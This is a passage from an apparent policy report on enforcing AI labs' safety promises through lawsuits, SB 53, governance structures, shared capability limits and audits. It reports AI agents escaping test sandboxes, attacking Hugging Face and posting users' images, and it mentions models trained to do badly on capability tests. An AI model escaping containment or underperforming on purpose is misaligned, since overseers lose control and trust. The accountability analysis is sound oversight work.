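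Such suits can be expensive. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, notes that these suits followed an $18 billion settlement by Meta over children's safety. Arkansas, like Florida, wants $10,000 per violation, and it has also asked for a pause on testing advanced models, according to Stan (2026), in *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*. The total depends on what a court counts as a violation. The maximum would be $2 million if it counted 200 misleading advertisements, but $10 billion if it counted a million users who saw them.

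### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers, according to the Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). The day before, several labs had signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for outside auditors. The FTC had opened its investigation in the summer, so it was not a response to that week's events.

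A spokesperson later confirmed that the FTC had issued subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The details come from *Scoop* (Curi, 2026), which cites one unnamed person. That person said each demand runs to more than 50 pages and asks for marketing materials as well as documents on security incidents and safeguards, and that the agency also plans to make senior executives testify.

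If the account is right, the FTC will be able to compare what the labs told customers with what they knew. It can also decide in advance which documents to examine, which avoids the selection problem that affects leaks and court exhibits. The FTC has not accused either lab of deceiving anyone, and by early October it had not said whether it was pursuing deception, unfairness or both.

### SB 53 and GPT-5.3-Codex

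California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals more directly with safety promises. It requires large AI developers to publish a framework for preventing catastrophic risks and to follow it, and it bans misleading statements about their compliance. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes a catastrophic risk as an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. A developer may change its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

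Since the start of 2026, it has been illegal for a lab in California to ignore its own safety framework, even if no customer ever read it. Before then, a lab that did so risked embarrassment and perhaps a deception claim.

The first public dispute came within weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first of its models that it classed as a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's framework required safeguards to stop such a model from deceiving its overseers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", but said the safeguards were necessary only when a high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had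 published this interpretation in the safety report released with the model.

OpenAI also said the model had not shown such autonomy in its tests and its internal experts agreed. But it admitted it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on substitute measures. The Midas Project responded that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous tasks. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and thought the rule was unambiguous.

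The timing counts against OpenAI, which clarified the rule on the day the rule would have applied, but that doesn't make its interpretation wrong. Dated drafts of the framework, or messages between the people who wrote it, could show whether they had always meant the safeguards to depend on autonomy. If the first mention of "in conjunction with" dates from the week before the release, OpenAI reinterpreted its promise to fit the model. Such records matter legally because SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

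The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny an investigation. There has been no public finding either way. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law demands so little. In effect, a company picks its own safety plan, can change it, and only has to follow it and be honest about it.

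### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the July attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, already had an agreement with OpenAI about its corporate restructuring. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws on its first page, neither of them SB 53. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other covers public nuisance, which is roughly a harm to rights that the whole community shares.

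The nuisance claim does not depend on anything OpenAI said about safety. California alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, with their safeguards removed, in a flawed environment, and that hundreds of agents then attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days.

The claim that OpenAI misled people rests on its public statements. According to California, OpenAI told customers and the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes (isolated environments) strong enough to contain them. The state calls these assurances misleading and alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The complaint's introduction paraphrases the assurances, so anyone judging the case needs to read the original statements. Breaking an internal policy would also break a public commitment only if OpenAI had told outsiders that it followed the policy.

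California alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped, which leaves open the central question of whether the company's public commitments differed from its private reasoning. They did if executives saw the signs and went on giving assurances. If OpenAI missed the signs, its monitoring was worse than it had claimed, but its leaders may have believed the claim. The emails in which two employees warned executives about monitoring would be important evidence on this question, as would any reply defending the existing system.

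The state does not seem to have such records yet. It served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state says in the complaint that it has received publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and it accuses OpenAI of stonewalling.

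*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seemed to "single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major lab had found. He added that the company took such behaviour seriously and had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Other labs have disclosed similar incidents, which is relevant to whether the state is being fair but doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI described its own safeguards inaccurately. No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

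A private suit filed four days earlier does name the other labs. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. They use the same competition law as the state, but private plaintiffs, unlike the attorney general, can sue only if they lost money or property because of the practice. The claims in this suit, too, are still only allegations.

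### Which gaps the law can reach

A regulator who has found a gap still needs a law that covers it. The table matches each kind of gap from the Larkfield story with the most likely legal route in the United States.

| Gap | Most likely route | What private records would help to prove |
|---|---|---|
| A promise never meant | Fraud or deceptive practice | That leaders had other plans when they made it |
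| A promise that outlived its reasons | Deceptive practice, if the lab kept repeating it to customers | When leaders changed their minds |
| A reinterpreted promise | SB 53, if the promise is in the lab's safety framework | What its authors meant by the words |
| A promise kept for other reasons | Probably none | Nothing a court would need |

No single legal route covers every audience for a lab's public commitments. Larkfield's eight researchers were employees, so they would probably have to sue for fraud themselves, and a donor would have to rely on charity law. A regulator who wants to protect people like them may need a new rule.

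### Whether liability teaches labs to promise less

The main objection is that lawyers will tell labs to make vaguer promises and keep fewer records. This reasoning is valid but incomplete. Suppose Larkfield can promise test results "within thirty days of each release" or say only that it is "committed to timely disclosure". The specific promise is worth 10 to Larkfield in recruits and customers, and the vague one is worth 6. Larkfield has a 20% chance of paying a penalty over the specific promise and a 5% chance over the vague one.

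| Penalty | Value of specific promise | Value of vague promise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 5.5 |
| 20 | 6 | 5 |
| 40 | 2 | 4 |
| 80 | −6 | 2 |

Larkfield switches to the vague promise when the penalty passes about 27. The regulator can raise that threshold without lowering the penalty. If a lab that promptly admits a missed deadline pays nothing, and this cuts the risk of a penalty on the specific promise to 8%, Larkfield will keep making that promise until the penalty passes about 133. However, the example makes a world with no penalties look better than it would be, because it assumes that people would value the specific promise just as highly if breaking it carried no penalty.

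The AI Safety Index found that four labs had weakened the wording of their commitments. Competition explains this at least as well as SB 53, which made frameworks enforceable in January 2026. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally a month later, which looks suspicious, but Holden Karnofsky says he began arguing for the change in February 2025, about seven months before California passed the law.

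Anthropic's response to SB 53 is better evidence of caution. In December 2025 it published a separate framework to comply with the law and kept the RSP as a voluntary policy. The company can now set more ambitious goals in the RSP without making them enforceable under SB 53, but readers have to know which document binds it. Deceptive-practice law may still apply to what Anthropic says about the RSP.

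There is less evidence that SB 53 has improved disclosure. The large American labs all have frameworks, but they had published them before the law took effect. Labs did disclose a great deal in 2026 while legal pressure was growing. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, seven weeks after Florida sued it, and Anthropic reported its own incidents nine days later. Brinsa recounts that in September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had posted 53 ChatGPT users' images on outside websites. Liability had not stopped either company from disclosing incidents, but OpenAI could hardly have kept the Hugging Face attack secret, because Hugging Face had discovered it itself.

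California's lawyers then wrote in their complaint that OpenAI had admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. They also accused OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents. This will worry any company lawyer, because OpenAI's admission became a prominent part of the lawsuit against it, and more admissions could make the suit worse.

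Research on company reporting suggests that the threat of liability for silence can bring bad news out sooner, but that being sued over its own statements can make a company disclose less. Douglas Skinner's *Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad News* (1994) found that American companies gave early warning of about 25% of large negative earnings surprises, compared with less than 10% of other earnings announcements. One reason is that shareholders can sue over bad news that a company withheld. Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk's *Shareholder litigation and changes in disclosure behavior* (2009) found that companies already sued over their disclosures tended to disclose less afterwards. Earnings are much easier to define than loss of control over an AI agent, so the comparison is only suggestive.

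A regulator can use both findings. It can require labs to report particular events by a deadline, so that saying nothing is also a violation. It can set the minimum content of a framework, so that a lab cannot comply by promising very little. It can also treat a false statement more leniently if the lab corrects it promptly than if somebody else exposes it.

Records are harder to protect than promises, because nobody can fine a lab for an email its executives decided not to write. The regulator can require the lab to keep certain documents, such as test results and the reasons for approving a release, and can look for copies elsewhere. According to Brinsa, the FTC plans to request information from METR, which investigated the Hugging Face attack. An outside evaluator's files are valuable because the lab cannot edit them. But if every evaluation goes to a regulator, labs will have a reason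 to show evaluators less, so an agency should ask the lab first when it can get the same facts there.

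## Choosing a device that holds a lab to its word

A lab that could be fined for breaking a promise may still break it if the gain is large enough. Leaving conscience aside, a promise holds when

p × (F + R) > G

where G is what the lab gains by breaking the promise, p is the chance that someone detects the breach, F is the penalty, and R is what the lab then loses in reputation.

Suppose Larkfield could gain $500 million by releasing a model without the tests it promised. The chance of detection is 30%, and the fine is $1 million, the most that California's SB 53 allows for one violation. To deter the release, the fine plus the reputational loss (F + R) must exceed 500 / 0.3 = $1,667 million, so the reputational loss has to be about $1.67 billion. A fine ten times as large would lower that figure by only $9 million, but better detection would lower it a lot.

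| Chance of detection | Reputational loss needed, with a $1 million fine |
|---|---|
| 10% | $5.0 billion |
| 30% | $1.67 billion |
| 60% | $832 million |
| 90% | $555 million |

A legislature would have to raise the fine to about $834 million to get the same effect as doubling detection from 30% to 60%. Reputational damage is unlikely to make up the difference, because a loss of more than a billion dollars would have to come mainly from customers, who give little attention to safety policies.

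The formula also treats the lab as one person. An executive who plans to sell his shares next year may break a promise that the company would do better to keep, because he gets the gain and later owners bear the reputational loss.

A lab can also rewrite a promise instead of breaking it. Suppose rewriting a policy would cost Larkfield $20 million in bad press and lost recruits. Larkfield will then rewrite any promise that would cost more than that to keep, however large the fine for breaking the old version. If rewriting costs almost nothing, as it does for some texts, the promise barely binds the lab. OpenAI, for example, changed its mission statement six times in nine years (Gioino, 2026).

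Anyone comparing commitment devices should ask who can enforce each one, who can change it, and how well it has worked when keeping the promise went against the lab's interests.

### Nonprofit control and the removal of Altman

OpenAI's founders gave a nonprofit board control of the business so that investors could not overrule the mission. The bylaws let a majority of directors remove any other director without warning. On 17 November 2023, the four directors other than Sam Altman and Greg Brockman dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

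Within three days, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed it too. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered Altman and his colleagues jobs in a new research team. The dismissal also threatened a planned sale of employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Altman was back by 22 November, and only one of the four directors who had dismissed him kept a seat. A law firm's inquiry concluded in March 2024 that his behaviour "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board. OpenAI released no written report of the inquiry.

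The board had all the legal power it needed, but it couldn't use that power without wrecking the company it was supposed to control. If 97% of the staff had left, the nonprofit would have controlled some chips and an office lease but almost no employees. Any penalty has this weakness if it hurts the enforcer more than the party being punished.

The directors made their position worse by explaining so little. Helen Toner, one of the four, said six months later that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. The staff might have reacted differently if they had seen evidence of this in November. The episode is also an imperfect test of nonprofit control as a commitment device, because the board never publicly accused Altman of breaking a particular public commitment. People who think the dismissal was a mistake can reasonably say that the employees were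 the check that worked.

### OpenAI's agreement with California

When OpenAI set out to restructure, it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object, since both supervise charities. The California Attorney General's Office, in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), described a year and a half of investigation and extensive negotiations. The resulting agreement, the California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), is dated 27 October 2025. Its main conditions are these:

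- *Control.* The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, keeps a special class of shares. They give it the sole right to appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them.
- *Safety decisions.* On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- *Power to halt releases.* The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board. It can require extra safeguards or stop a release, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds.
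- *Notice.* The Foundation must tell the attorney general at least 21 days before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, the loss of its right to appoint directors, or a move of either headquarters out of California.
- *Enforcement.* Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing.

The Foundation's control comes from the special shares, not from the size of its stake. The stake was about 26%, or $130 billion, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

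These conditions are much harder to escape than a promise on a website, because an outsider can take OpenAI to court over them and OpenAI cannot cancel them alone. But the agreement sets no penalty for a breach. The 21 days give the attorney general time to examine a change but no explicit power to veto it, so he would probably have to use his general authority over charities to stop one. The Foundation can alter the committee's powers after giving notice, and can decide for itself whether to give up its special shares. In *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the Delaware Department of Justice set a similar condition on notice of significant changes in governance.

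In one clause, California agreed not to object on condition that OpenAI had disclosed all facts material to the review. If an internal document later showed that executives had planned something they did not disclose, the attorney general might have grounds to reopen the matter.

### The first year of the agreement

Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its powers. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that it had twice formally requested a delay of a model, that its requests for more data had delayed others, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026) quotes this testimony and calls it encouraging, although the coalition regards the restructuring as a major loss for the public.

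The coalition is more worried about the Hugging Face attack. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious agent activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later. The committee can't halt work over incidents it isn't told about, and outsiders don't know whether anyone had told it about the earlier escapes.

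The committee's clearest power is to stop a release, which would not have helped either, because the models attacked from inside a test. OpenAI also had to give the committee a right to approve actions on safety and security, and that right may cover testing. OpenAI has not published the contract that defines it.

Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to oversee the company. Its committee consists of part-time directors, who would need staff to go through test logs. The agreement entitles the Foundation to reasonable support from the company free of charge, and if the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. So if the committee is short of staff, the Foundation can ask for more, and an investigator should find out whether it has asked.

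Most of the people who would make that request also sit on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year, counts 11 Foundation directors, only two of whom are not on the company's board. The agreement required the Foundation to have a second such director within a year, and it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, about six weeks before the deadline. The report card concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, "but not the intent".

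It also lists business ties that could affect directors' judgement. For example, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held personal stakes.

OpenAI sees the arrangement differently. Its *Built to benefit everyone* claims that the restructuring keeps the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry, and that the company is better for the changes it made after talking to the attorneys general. During the negotiations, OpenAI had told Bonta that a petition against its plans contained "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus (OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025)).

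OpenAI has a decent case that it has kept the terms outsiders can check. It appointed the second director on time, and by Kolter's account the committee has delayed models without resistance. The critics mostly complain that the terms demand too little. Christiano's appointment is some evidence against the idea that the Foundation wants only compliant directors. On the day he joined, he wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

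California's suit over the Hugging Face attack names both OpenAI and the Foundation as defendants, but the suit's claims aren't based on the agreement. The agreement requires OpenAI to give the California Attorney General's office timely information about its operations, yet the Attorney General accuses the company of thwarting the investigation. If that is true, a right to information is of little use until someone enforces it in court.

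### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* points out that this status leaves the board to decide how to weigh the public purpose against shareholders' interests. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue over how the board balances the two, so a researcher or legislator who relied on one of Anthropic's promises could not.

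Anthropic therefore added a second device, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it announced in September 2023. As the company described it then, five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic would hold a special class of shares that would let them elect and remove a growing number of directors, eventually a majority of the board. Trustees would serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. The Trust appointed Jay Kreps, a software executive, to the board in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025.

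The trustees act through the directors they elect, so they cannot stop a release themselves. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic's 2023 description did not say how large, which matters because a few big investors might be able to reach a low threshold together. Anyone who relies on the Trust can look for the current figure in the prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale.

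The Trust did not prevent Anthropic from replacing its commitment to pause with graded goals in February 2026. Its job is to protect the company's purpose rather than any single policy, and the trustees may have agreed with the change, so this doesn't prove the Trust failed. But people who saw the Trust as a guarantee of the pause were mistaken. The Trust has also never faced a crisis like OpenAI's in November 2023. If its directors dismissed a popular chief executive, most of the staff might oppose them too.

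### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

OpenAI's Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, makes an unusual promise to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. The Charter suggests that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years.

In a register of promises, the clause would score well for its strong verb and poorly on almost everything else. OpenAI decides what counts as artificial general intelligence, how close a rival is to building it, and whether that rival shares its values. A company is unlikely to conclude that its main competitor is both ahead and more deserving. The rival would also have to accept the help, and competition law might limit how closely the two could cooperate.

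The 2025 agreement requires the company to publish the Charter, and says the Charter describes the principles the company will use to carry out its mission. Not For Private Gain reads this as a duty to adopt those principles, and asks OpenAI to confirm that it still stands by the clause and explain what it has done to prepare. The agreement's list of changes that require 21 days' notice doesn't mention the Charter.

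The question is more pressing than it was in 2018. According to Christiano, OpenAI has predicted that AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. Full automation of research differs from the Charter's trigger, but it is close enough that OpenAI should be able to say which projects it would assist and who would decide.

### Why a lone pause is hard to sustain

A promise to pause hurts a lab most when its competitors keep going. Suppose Larkfield has one rival, and each can pause or continue. The table lists Larkfield's payoff first and the rival's second. The numbers are invented and include the value each lab puts on avoiding a catastrophe.

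| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Larkfield pauses | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| Larkfield continues | 10, 0 | 4, 4 |

If the rival pauses, Larkfield gets 10 by continuing and 8 by pausing. If the rival continues, Larkfield gets 4 by continuing and 0 by pausing. So Larkfield continues either way, and so does its rival. They end up with 4 each, although each would get 8 if both paused.

An unconditional promise to pause commits Larkfield to accepting 0 if the rival continues. Its leaders may mean the promise when they make it, but they will be under great pressure to drop it as soon as the rival pulls ahead. Suppose Larkfield instead promises to pause for as long as the rival does. If the rival believes this and each lab can see what the other is doing, the rival has to choose between 8, with both pausing, and 4, with both continuing, so it will pause.

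This works only if each lab would soon notice the other cheating, because a lab that continues in secret still gets 10. But even when a condition does not produce a joint pause, it can make a promise more honest. A lab that knows it would not pause while others kept going can say so in advance, as Anthropic did in the 2024 version of its policy.

A lab that wants to drop a conditional commitment needs only one careless competitor to give it an excuse. If each of four rivals independently has a 20% chance in a given year of doing something that appears to trigger the escape clause, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59%. The lab that wrote the clause usually decides whether it has been triggered.

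### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI added such a clause to its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. OpenAI may adjust its requirements under the clause if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

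Public acknowledgement is the most useful of these conditions, because outsiders can check it. OpenAI judges the other conditions itself, and the one about overall risk becomes easier to satisfy as the industry gets worse, because once a dangerous model is available to everyone, a second one adds little danger. Five labs could each be right that their own contribution is small, and together abandon a safeguard they had all promised. Staying "more protective" than the least careful company in the industry is also a low standard.

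Several changes would make the clause harder to abuse. An outside evaluator could decide whether the trigger had occurred, and OpenAI could publish the evidence. The exception could cover only the safeguard that the rival lacked, and could lapse after 90 days unless the evaluator renewed it. OpenAI could still respond to competitors under these terms.

A lab hardly needs an escape clause if its strictest promises are in a document that nobody can enforce. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and European rules. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. Among other things, the new framework leaves out the commitment to stop further development of a model that reaches a "critical" level of capability. It also mostly covers models released to outsiders, whereas the older framework covers internal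 use too.

The older framework has still influenced what OpenAI does. When its Astra model approached the critical level in cybersecurity, OpenAI paused some of its training and evaluation. But the framework had never specified the safeguards such a model would need. OpenAI had said in it that it would add them before any model got that far, but had not done so when Astra did. The company announced on 18 August 2026 that it would update the text. It was therefore choosing its safeguards when it already had a nearly finished model, which is when a lab has the most to gain from weak ones.

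### The proposal for shared limits

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed a solution to the pausing problem. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, according to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026). Under their proposal, frontier labs would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits would rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved, and labs would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before each increase.

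If every lab accepted the same limit, each could stop without falling behind the others. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI, acting alone, had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost", as The Rupture Brief reported in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). So a lab can pause alone for a while, but this example isn't evidence that it could do so for a year.

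Labs that share a limit on capability need a common way to measure it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text after pretraining, its first stage of training. Labs usually report the logarithm of perplexity, known as the loss. A lower loss means better predictions, so a limit on capability would set a minimum loss. OpenAI measures the loss on internal code that it keeps out of the training data. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems. With natural logarithms, that is a fall in perplexity from about 2.7 to 2.1, as if the model were choosing among 2.1 equally likely continuations instead of 2.7.

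Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December with his company's figures and several objections. Each lab tests on its own private code, so a loss of 0.76 at OpenAI doesn't mean the same thing as a loss of 0.76 at Anthropic. A lab approaching the floor could also easily game the measure by switching to code that is harder to predict, which would raise its reported loss without any change to the model.

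Kaplan's other main objection is that the loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. Most of that gap comes from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training. If labs agreed to cap only pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, and Kaplan warned that this "may be a more dangerous path".

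Kaplan works for OpenAI's closest competitor, which has its own interest in where a limit falls. But his argument about private code follows from OpenAI's own description of the measure, so it doesn't depend on trusting him. Labs could fix that problem by having an outside body test every model on the same secret text. The gap between GPT-4o and o1 is harder to deal with and would take several measures, including tests of the finished model. Labs can game those tests too, for instance by training a model to do badly on them.

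The Rupture Brief reports that Altman and Brockman's essay names no outside verifier or government overseer, while Kaplan's post raises the idea of embedding evaluators in labs. Without a verifier, a breach is unlikely to be detected, and a lab could gain enormously by secretly exceeding a limit that everyone else respects. As of early December 2026, the labs had agreed on no limit, so the proposal states only what OpenAI says it would accept. An investigator could partly judge the proposal's sincerity by whether OpenAI accepts an outside measure it does not control.

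### Why publishing a promise is not enough

Medicine has tried precise, dated, public promises on a large scale. Before a clinical trial begins, researchers register the outcomes they will measure, so that they cannot later report only the flattering ones. They may change the outcomes if they say so when they publish. The CONSORT reporting guideline, which 585 journals endorse, sets out these rules.

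In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked whether five leading journals followed it. They compared every trial report the journals published during six weeks in late 2015 with the plan its researchers had filed before the trial started. Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had at least one undeclared discrepancy. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes without disclosing that they were new.

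The 87% includes trials that dropped only one minor outcome as well as trials that dropped their main result, so it is not the share of trials that would mislead a doctor. A better measure of serious problems is the 13 trials (19%) that failed to report at least one planned main outcome anywhere in the paper.

The team then sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials.

| Journal | Trials checked | Letters sent | Letters published |
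|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 67 | 58 | 23 |

The *BMJ* published the letters it received only as online comments, and *The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to publish its letters. The *New England Journal* said that it had never required authors to comply with CONSORT, although it was listed among the journals that endorse CONSORT. *JAMA* and the *New England Journal* said they lacked the space to report every planned outcome, but the papers in the study included an average of 5.4 undeclared new ones. The *New England Journal* added that any interested reader could compare a paper with the registered plan. The team's own comparisons took between one and seven hours per trial.

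The *Annals* editors made a better objection, that a plan can turn out to be wrong and that sticking to it "is not an altar at which to worship". But CONSORT allows changes that are declared in the paper, and the team had counted those as correct. AI labs should get the same treatment when they declare a change to a safety rule.

Registration made breaches detectable, but almost nobody spent the hours needed to check for them, and when somebody did, a journal could reject their letter and change nothing. In the incentive condition, F and R were close to zero, so making breaches detectable gave researchers and editors little reason to change. A public register of AI labs' promises would have the same problem unless someone had the job of checking it and the labs had to respond to the findings.

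### Matching the device to the gap

A device gives a lab a reason to keep a promise after the original motive has gone. It can't make the lab's leaders believe in the promise, but that hardly matters when the lab keeps it for reasons other than the ones it gave.

A lab's insincere promise is easiest to prevent before anyone relies on it. Suppose the eight researchers who joined Larkfield had asked for a contract that paid each of them $1 million if the lab stopped publishing. Founders who meant to keep publishing could have signed at little expected cost. Larkfield's founders had already agreed to stop, so they would have expected to pay $8 million. They would probably have refused to sign, and the researchers would have learned from the refusal that the promise was insincere.

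When a lab's original reasons for a promise no longer hold, the promise needs an enforcer who doesn't share the lab's new reasoning, such as a trustee who owns no stock in the lab. To keep the lab from reinterpreting the promise, the wording must be specific and someone outside the lab must have the final say on what it means.

| Device | Who can enforce it | Who can change it | Gap it can prevent |
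|---|---|---|---|
| Contract with the people who rely on the promise | Those people, in court | Both sides together | A promise never meant |
| Nonprofit control | The nonprofit's board | Mostly the same board | A promise that outlived its reasons, if the board is well informed and the staff accept its decision |
| Agreement with an attorney general | The attorney general, in court | Both sides together | A reinterpreted promise, where the wording is specific |
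| Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trustees, through the directors they elect | Among others, a large enough majority of shareholders | A promise that outlived its reasons because investors wanted something else |
| OpenAI's clause on assisting a rival | In practice, only OpenAI | OpenAI | None reliably |
| Escape clause | Usually the lab itself | The lab | A promise never meant, because the lab admits in advance when it would stop keeping it |
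| Shared limit | The other labs, if outsiders can verify it | The labs together | A promise that outlived its reasons because a rival pulled ahead |
| Public register | Anyone can check it, but nobody can impose a penalty | Whoever made the promise, though the old text stays visible | A reinterpreted promise, if the lab has to respond |

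## Setting up an audit that reports truthfully

The medical journals had a public register of researchers' plans, but nobody had the job of comparing those plans with the papers. An audit gives outsiders the job of comparing a lab's public claims with its internal evidence. How honestly they report depends largely on what the lab and the regulator settle before the work starts: which claim to audit, who picks and pays the auditor, what the auditor may see, who may publish the findings, and what happens if the findings are bad.

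### Choosing the claim

"Larkfield is safe" is too vague to audit. "Larkfield tested whether its new model would help with biological weapons, and released the model because it passed" is specific enough, but it combines a claim about conduct with a claim about reasoning.

An auditor checks Larkfield's conduct by reading the test logs, confirming that the released model is the one Larkfield tested, and rerunning some of the tests. These checks don't show why Larkfield released the model. Suppose the tests ended on 3 March with a pass, but a memo from 1 March records that the executives had already decided to release the model on 5 March regardless of the results. Larkfield would pass an audit of its conduct but fail an audit of its reasoning. This matters because executives who decide this way could also release a model that fails its tests.

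To learn the lab's private reasoning, the auditor needs board minutes, release memos with their earlier drafts, budgets, and the messages between the people who decided. She should interview each of those people separately, and also anyone who argued against them. She also needs a complete list of meetings and documents to choose from, because a lab that decides which documents she sees can largely determine what she concludes.

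Before the auditor starts reading, Larkfield should write down its stated rationale and have an executive sign it, so that it can't adjust the explanation to fit what she finds. A partial precedent is the 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, for which OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist". The answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). Written answers can be false, but a false one gives an investigator a specific, dated statement.

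An auditor who can't read the whole archive can draw a random sample. If 5% of Larkfield's safety decisions had a private reason that conflicted with the public one, a sample of 60 decisions would include at least one such conflict 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). But if the only evidence of a conflict were one memo among 10,000 documents, a sample of 60 documents would have a 0.6% chance of including it. So she should read everything about the most important decisions, such as the release of a major model, and sample the rest.

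Labs can lawfully withhold some records. In the United States, showing a lawyer's advice to an outside auditor can forfeit the protection that keeps that advice out of court, so a lab may have an honest reason to withhold it. But the same protection gives labs an incentive to copy a lawyer into awkward discussions so that they can withhold those too. The auditor can at least report how many documents the lab withheld and which decisions they concerned.

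### Who picks and pays: the Gujarat experiment

In most industries, companies choose and pay their own auditors. The best experiment on how much this matters took place in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the law there has required heavily polluting factories to have an environmental audit. Auditors visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the state regulator.

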